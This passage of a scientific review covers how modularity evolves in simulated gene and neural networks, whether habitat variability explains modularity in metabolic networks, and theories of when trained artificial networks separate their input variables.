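Another pressure towards modularity arises when one network has to do several things. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off. The cells of a body share the same genes but need different ones to be active, so the same network must be able to settle into several patterns of activity, depending on which genes are active at the start.

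In the model, each gene $i$ has a state $s_i$ of 1 (active) or −1 (inactive), which it updates by the rule

$$s_i(t+1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\Big),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if gene $j$ activates gene $i$, −1 if it represses it and 0 if there is no link. The function $\sigma$ gives 1 for a positive sum and −1 otherwise. A network scored well if it returned to the required pattern after random disturbances to the starting states.

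Espinosa-Soto and Wagner evolved 200 populations for 500 generations to hold pattern I, then for 1,500 more to hold both pattern I and a new pattern II. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states. Modularity increased in most populations, and the modules tended to match the two sets of genes. In one example, the normalised score rose from −0.1 to 0.7, on a scale where 0 is the average Q of 1,000 comparable random networks and 1 is the highest Q among them. In longer runs, the increase lasted for at least 10,000 more generations with no further change of goal.

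The update rule shows why. Let $u$ be the total influence on a gene from its own set in pattern I, and $v$ the total influence from the other set. For a gene that keeps its state, the sum is $u+v$ in pattern I and $u-v$ in pattern II, because the other set has reversed. These have the same sign only if $|u|$ is greater than $|v|$. For a gene that has to switch, the sums are $u+v$ and $-u+v$, which have opposite signs under the same condition. Each gene therefore has to receive more influence from its own set than from the other.

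Modularity did not increase when the networks had to hold only one pattern, or when all ten genes differed between the two patterns. The second case creates no conflict because reversing every gene reverses every sum, so a network that holds one pattern will usually hold its mirror image too. Adding a third pattern that divided the genes into smaller groups increased modularity again. As with changing goals, the networks then acquired a new pattern faster if it recombined the states of existing modules than if it was random.

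In 2018, Espinosa-Soto used a closely related model to test whether sparseness could explain this result. He varied how readily mutations added links, so that the average number of links ranged from about 21 to 71 out of a possible 100. Selection for the second pattern increased modularity at every density. The average score for the predicted division, in standard deviations above comparable random networks, rose from −0.14 to 2.57 in networks with about 30 links, and from 0.07 to 1.29 in those with about 71. The networks did not become sparser as they became more modular. So in this model, sparseness strengthens the effect but is not necessary for it.

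### Why modular networks did not take over

In nature, once a modular structure has evolved, the whole species usually has it. In the gene-network problem, however, Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) found in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* that modular networks appeared but remained a minority.

The outcome also depended on the evolutionary algorithm. In Qin and colleagues' first experiments, modularity fell after they added the second pattern. Their algorithm copied the ten best networks unchanged into every generation and chose parents through small tournaments. When they stopped this copying and chose parents in proportion to their fitness, modularity rose, as in the original study.

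From each of 40 runs, they then picked the fittest of the most modular networks and the least modular of the fittest networks. The first kind averaged a Q of 0.50 and a fitness of 0.948, while the second averaged a Q of 0.17 and a fitness of 0.950. The two kinds ranked the same way on a harder problem with 15 genes and seven patterns.

When Qin and colleagues deleted all the links between modules in the 40 less modular networks, 24 of the networks became fitter. In many cases, fitness rose steadily as they removed the links one by one. The mutation rule also favoured deletions, because the networks had more links than the rule tended to maintain, but the networks did not evolve this way.

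Qin and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suspected random variation in the fitness scores. They tested each network on 75 randomly disturbed starting states, redrawn every generation, whereas Espinosa-Soto and Wagner had used 500. Their formula gives a maximum fitness of $1-e^{-3}$, or about 0.9502, so the less modular networks had reached the maximum, but one of them scored only 0.9472 in the link-deletion experiment. This suggests that some owed their perfect scores to an easy set of tests. Fitness differences this small would be hard to select for. Using the same tests in every generation did not solve the problem, because average Q was lower (0.29 against 0.34) and networks tended to get stuck where mutations made no difference to their fitness.

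Links between modules may also survive because, under the update rule, they only have to be weaker in total than the links within each module. A network can therefore hold both patterns without being very modular.

### Learning without forgetting

Artificial neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, because learning changes the connections that stored the old skill. Modules might prevent this catastrophic forgetting by storing the skills in separate parts of the network. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved two groups of networks that continued to learn during their lifetimes, one with a penalty for each connection and one without. Each group had 100 runs of 20,000 generations.

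Each network's lifetime lasted three years, and each year had a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Every day the network encountered that season's four foods and had to learn from reward and punishment which two were poisonous. The foods were the same every year, so a network that retained what it had learned in one summer had an advantage in the next. The summer and winter foods had separate inputs, which made the task easy to split by season. Some neurons could turn learning up or down in particular connections.

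A network that ate everything or nothing would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. The median score was 0.94 with a wiring cost and 0.78 without. Ellefsen and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but at the end of every season they erased what the networks had learned. Both groups now scored 0.91, which suggests that the advantage came from remembering earlier seasons. Networks without a wiring cost did better with the erasure, probably because what they learned in one season no longer interfered with what they learned in the other.

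The evidence that modules were responsible is weaker. Networks evolved with a wiring cost had a median Q of 0.25 and a median of 35.5 connections, against 0.20 and 82 without the cost, and a difference in density of that size can raise Q by itself. The clearest structural difference was that the reward and punishment inputs were in a different module from the food inputs in 31 per cent of runs with the cost and 4 per cent without. Networks with this division scored 0.87, against 0.80 for the rest, but the division separates learning from the choice of food rather than summer from winter. Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparseness itself might reduce forgetting.

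### Mutations, noise and duplication

The way mutations change weights can also favour modules. Most simulations mutate a weight by adding a random number to it, but *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* argues that multiplying by a random number is more realistic, because mutations have a roughly multiplicative effect on the strength of molecular binding. If two weights have to add up to 1, for example, additive mutations spread the population along the line of solutions, while multiplicative mutations gather it near the two solutions in which one weight is 0 and the other is 1. Multiplying a weight that is already close to zero usually changes it very little, so it tends to stay there.

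The same happens in networks with two layers of weights, where the product of the two weight matrices must equal a goal matrix. If the goal is a 3-by-3 matrix with no zeros, multiplicative mutations bring 6 of the 18 weights close to zero, the most that any exact solution allows. The network is sparse but has no separate modules. If each output should depend on only one input, 12 weights go to zero and each input gets its own path to its output. Networks evolved with additive mutations meet this second goal equally well without separate paths, because the second layer can undo almost any mixing done by the first. In these simulations, multiplicative mutations were enough to produce sparseness, but modules also required a separable goal. Modules did not require a connection cost or changing goals, although very strict selection could prevent them from evolving.

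Noise may also lead to modularity. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) cites simulations by Høverstad in which modularity evolved because of noise in the process that turns genes into a network. Modules could help because they confine an error to one part of the network.

Gene duplication could produce modules more directly, by copying a part that already works. Tosh, in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (2016), first tried to evolve modules without copying. The networks had 96 inputs in 12 blocks, and earlier work had shown that a fixed modular design performed well in networks of this size. But when the connections could evolve, 10,000 generations of selection for performance produced no more modularity than in randomly rewired networks. The evolved networks also performed worse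 than the fixed modular design, so evolution did not find the better solution.

Tosh then started with one small trained network and repeatedly duplicated everything, including the weights, until there were 16 modules. Fitness fell after each duplication, then recovered and generally rose above its previous level. This shows that growth by copying can work, but Tosh scheduled the copying and kept the modules separate. Each copy also received new inputs, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra information.

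### What each cause requires

| Cause | Does it need a separable task? | Does the goal have to keep changing? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing goals (Kashtan and Alon) | Yes, the goals must share subtasks | Yes |
| Connection cost (Clune and colleagues) | Not for a higher Q, but the evidence for matching modules comes from separable tasks | No |
| Several patterns in one network (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner) | Yes, some genes must switch together while others stay the same | No, adding a pattern once is enough |
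| Multiplicative mutations (*Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*) | Yes for modules, no for sparseness | No |
| Duplication (Tosh) | Not tested, since the inputs always came in separate blocks | No |

A separable task was not enough to produce modularity in the simulations that tested it. On the retina task, none of the 50 runs without a wiring cost separated the left and right pixels. With additive mutations, the weights did not become modular even when the goal was perfectly separable, and Tosh's networks did not become modular even though a good modular solution existed. When modules did evolve, something else acted against the links between them, such as a wiring cost, a mutation rule that kept weak links weak, or a second pattern that those links disrupted.

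Only the connection cost has raised modularity scores on a task that cannot be split, and those scores were Q values not corrected for network density. Comparing the evolved networks with random networks of the same density would show whether the cost creates any modular structure beyond the effect of sparseness.

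## Modularity in living organisms

If changing goals produce modules in nature as they do in simulations, species from variable environments should be more modular than species from stable ones. Biologists have tested this prediction mainly on metabolic networks, the sets of chemical reactions that turn nutrients into energy and building material. A genome shows which enzymes (the proteins that drive these reactions) an organism can make, so researchers can reconstruct the metabolism of hundreds of species by the same method.

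The first test came from the group behind the original simulations. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, sorted 117 species of bacteria into six classes, which they ranked from the most constant habitat to the most variable:

| Class | Habitat | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate | Always associated with a host | 35 |
| Specialised | Extreme places such as marine thermal vents | 5 |
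| Aquatic | Fresh water or sea water, without a host | 4 |
| Facultative | Free-living, but often associated with a host | 42 |
| Multiple | Several different kinds of environment | 28 |
| Terrestrial | Soil | 3 |

The ranking was a judgement based on how much physical conditions vary and how many other species are present. To check it, Parter and colleagues counted transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. These made up a larger share of the genes in the classes ranked as more variable, as expected if those bacteria had more changes to respond to. Three of the classes contain only 12 species in total, so the result depends mostly on comparing obligate bacteria with the facultative and multiple classes.

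In each network, the nodes were metabolites, the chemicals that the reactions consume and produce, and the links were reactions. Parter and colleagues left out water, ATP and other chemicals that take part in so many reactions that they would connect almost everything. They then rescaled the Q score in the same way as in the 2005 simulations:

$$Q_m=\frac{Q_{\text{real}}-Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}}-Q_{\text{rand}}}.$$

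$Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average score of 100 random networks with the same number of links at each node, and $Q_{\text{max}}$ is $1-1/M$ for a network with $M$ modules.

Modularity in bacteria rose with the variability of their habitat (correlation 0.63). The modules of bacteria from variable habitats usually matched a single metabolic function, such as making amino acids, while those of bacteria from constant habitats tended to mix several functions.

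Parter and colleagues suggest that a bacterium's metabolic goal consists of subgoals that come and go. For example, a cell can import the amino acid histidine when it is available nearby, but otherwise has to make it. *E. coli*, which moves between its host's gut and the outside world, has separate pathways for making histidine and purines, although both convert the same starting chemical into the same intermediate. *Buchnera*, a relative of *E. coli* that lives inside aphids, supplies its host with amino acids and so has to make histidine all the time. Its purine pathway relies on the histidine pathway for the intermediate, and the two have partly merged. This is only one case, but it shows how a constant goal could reduce modularity.

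### The effect of network size

Bacteria from variable habitats also have larger metabolic networks, and Parter and colleagues controlled for size in two ways. When they shrank every network to 60 metabolites by contracting linear pathways and loops and removing dead ends, the correlation was still 0.59. When they removed the effect of size statistically, it fell to 0.24. A correlation of 0.63 means that habitat accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in modularity, while 0.24 means that it accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation left after allowing for size. The statistical control is probably safer, because shrinking removes much more from a large network than from a small one, but it could be too strict if variable habitats favour modules partly by favouring larger networks.

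Modularity also increased with genome size in a study of 325 species by Kreimer and colleagues, which Janga and Babu (2008) review in *Network-based approaches for linking metabolism with environment*. Habitat still seemed to have an effect, since bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells and pathogens restricted to mammals had lower modularity scores than bacteria with a wider range of habitats. Pathogens that alternate between two hosts, such as an insect and a mammal, had relatively high scores. Kreimer and colleagues also reconstructed the likely networks of ancestral bacteria. Modularity tended to fall from ancestors to descendants, which they attributed to specialisation and the addition of peripheral reactions.

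Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, studied 1,021 species. Like Kreimer and colleagues, they used enzymes as the nodes and linked two enzymes if one uses a chemical that the other produces. Modularity scores correlated strongly with the number of enzymes (rank correlation 0.85), even after they rescaled the scores to remove the effect of size. They also found that the modularity score of a simple chain of nodes increases with its length, although a long chain is not intuitively more modular than a short one.

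Ranking the habitats by modularity gave much the same order as in the 2007 study, but ranking them by number of enzymes gave the same order too. Zhou and Nakhleh therefore compared species with similar numbers of enzymes. Modularity differed significantly between habitats in only 4 of the 16 groups that had enough species for a comparison. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference, so habitat may still have a small effect.

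A comparison of bacteria by Zhou and Nakhleh supports an effect of flexibility on modularity. They found that facultative bacteria, which can live with or without oxygen, had more modular networks than strict aerobes, which need oxygen, although the two groups did not differ significantly in their numbers of enzymes.

### Better reaction data and different ways to draw the network

The original correlation also depends on which reactions the database contains. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, reanalysed 115 of the 117 species using the same habitat classes. The rank correlation between modularity and habitat variability was 0.31 with an early version of a reaction database and −0.03 with the latest version. If the species were independent, the latter result would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.15, so these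 data are consistent with at most a weak link.

Networks built from the newer database had on average 59 per cent more metabolites and 69 per cent more links. In obligate bacteria, the additions were more often new pathways with new metabolites. In bacteria from more variable habitats, more of the new links connected metabolites that were already in the network. Takemoto suggests that these extra links blurred the boundaries between modules, and modularity did fall most in species from more variable habitats. Incomplete data may therefore have made these species look more modular than they were.

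Horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria acquire genes from other species, is another proposed cause of modularity that also lost support when the database was updated. Kreimer and colleagues had found that species with more transferred genes had more modular networks. In Takemoto's enzyme networks, that correlation was 0.37 with the early database and 0.12, no longer significant, with the latest.

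Results can also depend on whether the nodes are enzymes or metabolites. Zhou and Nakhleh found the association with habitat in enzyme networks, but could not reproduce it in metabolite networks that left out the most common chemicals, the kind Parter and colleagues had used. Bacteria that need oxygen had slightly less modular networks than those that live without it in Takemoto's metabolite data, but more modular networks in Zhou and Nakhleh's enzyme data. In both studies, bacteria from very hot places had less modular networks.

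It is also unclear how well these modules match a cell's functions. In *E. coli*, Zhou and Nakhleh found no one-to-one match between modules and known biochemical pathways, and most pathways were spread over several modules. A pathway is often a chain of reactions with few links, while the Q score is highest when modules are dense clusters. Enzymes in the same module had more similar functions than enzymes chosen at random, but this may simply be because they are close together in the network. Modules matched functions more closely in the 2007 study.

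### Shared ancestry and evidence from animals

Related species tend to have similar habitats and similar networks because they inherited both. If an ancestor moved into a host, lost some of its modularity and left ten descendants, a simple correlation would count that one event ten times. Parter and colleagues checked for this by comparing pairs of species, and found that closeness on the evolutionary tree correlated only weakly (0.1) with similarity in modularity. This suggests that species do not simply inherit their modularity scores, but it does not show how often a change of habitat came with a change in modularity.

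A more direct correction, called phylogenetically independent contrasts, uses differences between related lineages instead of the values for individual species. Takemoto (2015), in *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity*, studied 11 species of fruit fly and 14 mammals, and based habitat variability on the range of climates in which each species lives. The correction excluded only the platypus, which lacks the gene Takemoto used to build the mammals' evolutionary tree. In metabolite networks, modularity did not rise with habitat variability, with or without the correction. In the enzyme networks of mammals, a weak positive correlation disappeared after the correction. Takemoto and Yoshitake (2013), in *Limited Influence of Oxygen on the Evolution of Chemical Diversity*, similarly found that once they accounted for ancestry, metabolic networks were no larger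 in species that use oxygen than in those that do not.

Fly enzyme networks were an exception. In the corrected data, flies from more variable habitats had more modular enzyme networks (rank correlation 0.78). But they also had more duplicated genes, and when Takemoto analysed both factors together, gene duplication accounted for most of the variation in modularity. Duplicated genes often produce enzymes that use similar chemicals, which creates dense clusters in an enzyme network. A second enzyme for the same reaction adds no new link to a metabolite network. In mammals, the correlation between duplication and modularity was 0.41, which was not significant.

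These samples are too small to rule out a modest effect. To reach the usual threshold for significance, a correlation has to be about 0.6 with 11 species and about 0.53 with 14. A correlation as weak as the 0.24 that Parter and colleagues found after allowing for size would probably miss that threshold. For bacteria, samples are larger but the correction is harder to apply. Bacteria confined to narrow habitats tend to accumulate mutations faster, so a method that gives more weight to genetically distant species can give too much weight to these bacteria.

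*Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions* (Takemoto and Borjigin, 2011) also found no link between modularity and habitat in archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria. This is weak evidence, because most of the archaea studied live in specialised habitats that vary little.

### A variable habitat may not be separable

None of these studies measured whether habitats vary in separable ways. A bacterium in the "multiple" class lives in several kinds of place, and a fly with a high climate score has a range that covers several climates, but neither species necessarily faces the same subtasks in new combinations. In simulations, goals that changed at random did not produce modules, so habitat variability could have no overall effect on modularity even if modularly varying goals had a strong effect. Likewise, a positive correlation between habitat variability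 and modularity would be only indirect evidence that modularly varying goals produce modules.

The timing also differs. In the simulations, the goal stayed the same for many generations, and the population adapted to each change by mutation. A bacterium that runs out of histidine can switch on the pathway for making it within its lifetime, with no change to its genes. The same metabolic network therefore has to work in several environments, which makes it more like the gene networks that Espinosa-Soto and Wagner required to hold several patterns.

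Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011), in *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, studied modularity in simulated metabolic networks. They defined a module as a set of reactions whose rates can only change together, so an unbranched pathway counts as a module even though it has few links. Networks that had to sustain life in more chemical environments had more modules and more reactions that belonged to a module. They describe this increase as a by-product of having to survive in many environments, so it does not require selection for modularity itself.

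Among living species, modularity could also affect habitat. Zhou and Nakhleh point out that species with modular networks may adapt more easily and so spread into more habitats. To distinguish this from an effect of habitat on modularity, researchers would need to know which changed first in each lineage, or evolve organisms in controlled environments.

### Selection or the way mutations work

Modules might also arise without any advantage to the organism. Wagner, Pavlicev and Cheverud (2007) reviewed the evidence in *The road to modularity* and saw growing agreement that organisms are modular. They thought the main open question was whether natural selection creates the modules or mutations are biased towards producing them.

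Gene duplication is one possible source of such a bias. A copied gene starts with the same interactions as the original, and the two copies then gradually lose or change some of them. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* describes simulations in which this process alone produced networks with a modular structure similar to that of yeast protein interactions. Another proposal is that genes that regulate several functions together can change to regulate each one separately, without at first affecting the organism. This change could spread by chance and become useful only when the environment later changes.

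The main objection is that these processes can explain how modules appear, but not why they persist when non-modular alternatives work better. In one simulation in the review, cell-signalling pathways that had to respond to two signals became modular through duplication, but then tended to drift towards equally good non-modular forms. There is also evidence against duplication as the main source of new parts, at least in *E. coli*, where most transcription factors came from horizontal gene transfer and many similarities between duplicated genes evolved after the duplication.

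Explanations based on selection also have problems. In a mathematical model described in the same review, limiting each mutation to a few traits, as modules would, speeds up adaptation when only one trait is poorly adapted but can slow it when all of them are. Takemoto also argues that the simulations with changing goals depend on links being rewired as networks evolve, which is rare in metabolism. Metabolic networks rewire at less than 1 per cent of the rate of gene regulatory networks.

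Takemoto thinks the most plausible explanation for the modularity of metabolic networks is a neutral origin, one that doesn't depend on selection for modularity. Takemoto's earlier model of network growth reproduced this modularity without goals that change or parameters that had to be tuned to fit the data. Takemoto also cites a study by Holme, Huss and Lee that compared metabolic networks with chemical reactions in atmospheres, which do not evolve by natural selection, and found that the metabolic networks were modular, but not significantly so.

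The lack of a clear link with habitat is weaker support for a neutral origin. It counts against the idea that variable habitats select for modules, but selection could favour modules for other reasons, such as limiting damage or reducing connection costs, which need not depend on habitat variability. Takemoto notes that testing the connection-cost explanation would first require a suitable definition of connection cost in a metabolic network.

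## Theories of when a trained network separates its variables

Theorists can specify an artificial network's data exactly and, if the network is simple enough, prove which internal arrangement is best. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this for data with several source variables, to find when the best network gives each variable its own neurons and when it mixes several variables in one neuron. This depends mainly on which combinations of the variables' extreme values occur in the data. The variables do not have to be statistically independent for the network to separate them.

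### One mixed neuron or two separate ones

The theory concerns a linear autoencoder, a network that turns its inputs into the activity of a layer of neurons and then reconstructs the inputs from that activity. If $s$ is the list of source variables and $z$ the list of activities,

$$z = W_{\text{in}}\,s + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad s = W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z \ge 0.$$

The network has to recover every source exactly, and no activity can be negative, because a biological neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. Among all the networks that meet these two requirements, the best is the one that uses the least energy:

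$$\big\langle |z|^2 \big\rangle + \lambda\big(|W_{\text{in}}|^2 + |W_{\text{out}}|^2\big).$$

The first term is the sum of the squared activities, averaged over the data. The second is the sum of all the squared weights, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated sources, each with an average of zero. A mixed neuron has the activity $w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + b$. Its bias $b$ has to be large enough to keep the activity from going negative on any example, and a larger one would waste energy, so $b = -\min(w_1s_1 + w_2s_2)$. Two separate neurons could carry the same sources with the same weights, and their biases would be $b_1 = -\min(w_1s_1)$ and $b_2 = -\min(w_2s_2)$. Apart from the biases, the average squared activity is the same either way. The mixed neuron therefore uses less energy exactly when

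$$b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2.$$

If both weighted sources reach their minimums in the same example, then $b = b_1 + b_2$ and the mixed neuron is less efficient. Otherwise, it needs a smaller bias.

For example, suppose the data are the four corners (±1, ±1), all equally common, and both weights are 1. At the corner (−1, −1) the sum is −2, so the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2. Its squared bias is 4, while the squared biases of the separate neurons add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so separation is the better solution.

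Now suppose the data are the four points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The sources are again uncorrelated and have the same range, but whenever one is at an extreme, the other is zero. Their sum never falls below −1, so the squared bias is 1 for the mixed neuron and still 2 for the separate ones, which makes mixing the better solution.

The value of $s_1 + s_2$ alone does not determine both sources, so a network that encodes both needs a second neuron, such as one carrying $s_1 - s_2$. The outcome for this pair is the same as for the single mixed neuron. On the points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), the mixed pair has a total average squared activity of 4, compared with 6 for two separate neurons with the same total squared weight. On the four corners (±1, ±1), the totals are 12 for the mixed pair and 8 for the separate pair.

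Correlation between the sources does not change the result for the four corners. If making (1, 1) and (−1, −1) more common than the other two corners gives the sources a correlation of $c$, the single mixed neuron has an average squared activity of $6 + 2c$, compared with 4 for the separate neurons. Reversing the sign of one weight changes the mixed neuron's figure to $6 - 2c$. Both figures exceed 4 whenever all four corners occur, because $c$ is then strictly between −1 and 1. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the lower of the two is 4.2.

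### The general condition

The full theorem covers any number of sources and any finite dataset, provided that the network has more neurons than there are sources. Let $\bar{s}_j$ be source $j$ with its average subtracted and, if necessary, its sign reversed so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best network gives every source its own neurons if and only if, for every list of weights $w$ that mixes two or more sources,

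$$\Big(\min_i\, w\cdot\bar{s}^{(i)}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_jw_k\,\langle \bar{s}_j\bar{s}_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Big(w_j \min_i \bar{s}_j^{(i)}\Big)^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the examples. On the left are the squared bias of the mixed neuron and a term for the correlations between the sources. On the right is the total squared bias of the separate neurons. If even one choice of $w$ breaks the inequality, the best network contains some mixed neurons.

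The constant $\lambda$ does not appear, so the strength of the weight penalty makes no difference. Dorrell and colleagues prove that, if each source is represented at a fixed strength, the weight penalty is smallest when the sources occupy perpendicular directions in the layer's activity. Giving each source its own neuron satisfies this condition, but so does having one neuron encode $s_1 + s_2$ and another encode $s_1 - s_2$. The weight penalty is the same for both arrangements, so the penalty on activity determines which is optimal. If activity could be negative, the neurons would need no biases and the activity penalty would also be the same for both.

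The condition also has a geometric form. The matrix $F$ has the squared minimum of each source on its diagonal and minus the covariance of each pair of sources elsewhere. If $F$ defines an ellipse, $y^{\top}F^{-1}y = 1$, the best network separates the sources when the ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data. For two sources, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. In both worked examples, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square with corners (±1, ±1) but extends outside the diamond with corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Correlation narrows and tilts the ellipse without extending it beyond −1 or 1 in either variable, so it always fits inside the square.

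Range independence, in which the extreme values of the sources occur together in every combination, is therefore sufficient for separation but not necessary. If uncorrelated data fill the square evenly, the network still separates the sources when the same slice is missing from each corner, as long as the cuts do not reach the circle. At the top right, for instance, the data could stop at $s_1 + s_2 = 1.42$ instead of 2.

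With three or more sources, every pair can be range-independent even when the whole set is not. In the four points (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), any two of the variables take all four combinations of extremes. But the sum of all three never falls below −1, so a neuron that adds them has a squared bias of 1, compared with a total of 3 for separate neurons. Dorrell and colleagues' corollary requires only that each pair of sources be range-independent, so it does not exclude this example. Their proof, however, requires that all the sources can take their lowest values at the same time.

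Rare examples have a great deal of influence when the network must recover every source exactly. Dorrell and colleagues also trained networks that could accept some error in order to use less energy. The data were the four corners of a square, one of which made up only 1 per cent of the examples. The network separated the sources when errors were penalised heavily, but when they were penalised less, it reconstructed the rare corner poorly and mixed the sources. In practice, a combination of source values may therefore have to be common enough to be worth representing accurately before it affects whether the network separates the sources.

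The theorem also assumes that the network receives the sources separately, whereas a real input such as an image usually blends them. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extended the result to inputs that are linear mixtures of the sources. If two sources affect the inputs in similar ways, the weight penalty favours representing them in similar directions. This can make it best for the network to mix sources that it would otherwise have separated, or the reverse. Unlike in the original theorem, the strength of the weight penalty can also affect which is best.

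The 2026 paper also proves that, with enough neurons, every local optimum is a global optimum when the problem is to optimise the table of similarities between the network's responses to different examples. Gradient descent adjusts the weights rather than this table, so the result does not prove that training reaches the best network.

### Tests on trained networks

Both theorems describe the best possible network, so experiments are needed to find out whether training produces something like it. In small linear networks, the 2024 condition predicted the outcome closely. Removing one critical data point changed the result from separate to mixed neurons. A measure of how statistically dependent the sources were did not predict the result.

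Dorrell and colleagues tested a nonlinear network on a "what-where" task. Each input was an image of 81 pixels, divided into nine regions of nine, with one pixel on. The network was trained to output which region the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). It had 25 hidden neurons with the ReLU function, which outputs a neuron's total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training penalised squared weights and squared activities as well as errors. When the data contained all 81 combinations, the hidden neurons divided into one group for "what" and another for "where".

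The researchers then removed combinations from one corner of the 9-by-9 table of "what" and "where" values. This caused mixing, although removing a single combination was not enough. Removing combinations along the diagonals, starting from the centre, had far less effect, and the neurons did not become mixed even when the researchers also removed one combination from each corner. Duplicating examples along a diagonal correlated the two variables without removing any combination. This caused less mixing than removing combinations from a corner to make the variables equally dependent.

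Networks trained without the energy penalties and the limit on negative activity also solved the task, but each neuron responded to both variables. A separable task was therefore not enough by itself to produce separation, as in the evolutionary simulations.

In a nonlinear autoencoder with three sources and in a network trained on 12,288 images of a scene with six varying properties, removing the corners of the data again reduced separation more than removing central data or adding correlations did. The image network had different constraints, with heavily penalised weights and hidden variables that could take only certain fixed values.

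A further test addressed an apparent contradiction between two experiments on grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around. In one experiment, rewards stayed in fixed places during each day, and the cells responded to both position and reward. In the other, animals also spent periods foraging for randomly placed rewards, and the cells represented only position. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back as input, to track their position and their displacement from a reward. The networks developed neurons that mixed the two only when every training room had fixed rewards. Position and reward were correlated in most of the training sets, but the rooms with random rewards supplied combinations of the two that the fixed rooms lacked.

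These results are good evidence that the combinations in the data matter when a network has such constraints. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training. In the theory, the cost of activity is what favours separate neurons, and direct penalties on activity are less common in machine learning than ReLU neurons and penalties on squared weights. Experiments on language models have begun to address the separate question of energy costs in those models.

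### Networks that could separate a task but do not

A network's final arrangement can also depend on how it learns. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) worked out the whole course of gradient descent for linear networks with one hidden layer. One of their datasets has eight objects, each large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The network receives these three features and an index identifying the object. It has to produce left or right turns, each depending on a single feature, and one memorised action unique to the object.

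A network could learn the turns from the features alone, which would help it with objects it had never seen. The features vary in only three independent ways, so four randomly chosen objects have a 91 per cent chance of determining the mapping from features to turns. The complete mapping, including the index and the unique actions, requires all eight objects.

Jarvis and colleagues divided what the network learns into "modes", each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. When training starts from small random weights, the strength of a mode changes with time $t$ as

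$$a(t)=\frac{\sigma/\delta}{1-\left(1-\dfrac{\sigma}{\delta a_0}\right)e^{-2\sigma t/\tau}}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the starting strength, $\sigma$ measures how strongly the input and output patterns vary together, $\delta$ measures how much the input pattern varies, and $\tau$ sets the overall speed of learning. A mode grows from $a_0$ to $\sigma/\delta$, and modes with a larger $\sigma$ grow faster.

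In a densely connected network, the modes that produce the turns include the index among their inputs and the unique actions among their outputs. The network therefore never learns a fully separate mapping for the turns on any dataset in the family that Jarvis and colleagues studied. This standard is strict, since any use of the index counts as failure. With eight objects and one index input of strength 1 per object, their formulas imply that a fully trained network gets one-ninth of the signal for each turn from the index. The share rises to three-elevenths if the index appears three times in the input.

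When the network was divided only by its outputs, the module for the turns still received the index, so the problem remained. Only a network whose modules perfectly separated both the inputs and the outputs learned the turns from the features alone.

A test with nonlinear networks gave a similar result. The networks saw three handwritten digits in a row and had to label them in two ways, using 30 outputs to identify each digit separately and 1,000 outputs to identify the whole number from 0 to 999. A network with a separate stream of layers for each kind of label identified the individual digits in new images well, but a network with shared layers did not.

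Jarvis and colleagues designed the modules in advance in all these experiments, so the results show that modules would help but do not show whether training produces them. For dense linear networks, the theory is evidence that it does not, at least when the data contain another way to predict the same outputs.

### Learning speed can favour sharing

Linear networks can't switch a group of neurons on for some inputs and off for others, as a module for a particular task might require. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues extended the theory to ReLU networks, which can do this, in *Make Haste Slowly* (2025). They represented a ReLU network as a set of linear pathways, each active on only some examples, and worked out how fast different sets of pathways would learn.

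A small classification problem with three inputs illustrates the approach. Two of the inputs form an XOR pattern, which no straight boundary can separate, but the third makes a straight boundary possible if there is any gap between the classes along it. ReLU networks behaved like whichever set of pathways learned faster, and they used the nonlinear solution when half the gap was below about 0.82, even where a straight boundary was still possible.

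Jarvis and colleagues then gave networks an object and one of three contexts as input, and the networks had to list the object's properties. Some properties were the same in every context, and others applied in only one. A strictly modular network might have one pathway for the shared properties and one for each context. The trained network also behaved as if it had four pathways, one of them for the shared properties, but each of the other three was active in two contexts. These three produced some wrong outputs, which other pathways cancelled.

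This arrangement reduced the error fastest because the contexts could reuse the same neurons. The tendency toward it grew stronger with more contexts and more hidden layers. Of the theories discussed here, this one most directly describes the solution that training reaches, and the solution it describes has mixed selectivity with a regular structure instead of strict modules. The mathematics assumes that the weights line up with the main patterns in the data, and the detailed results come from a small family of artificial tasks.

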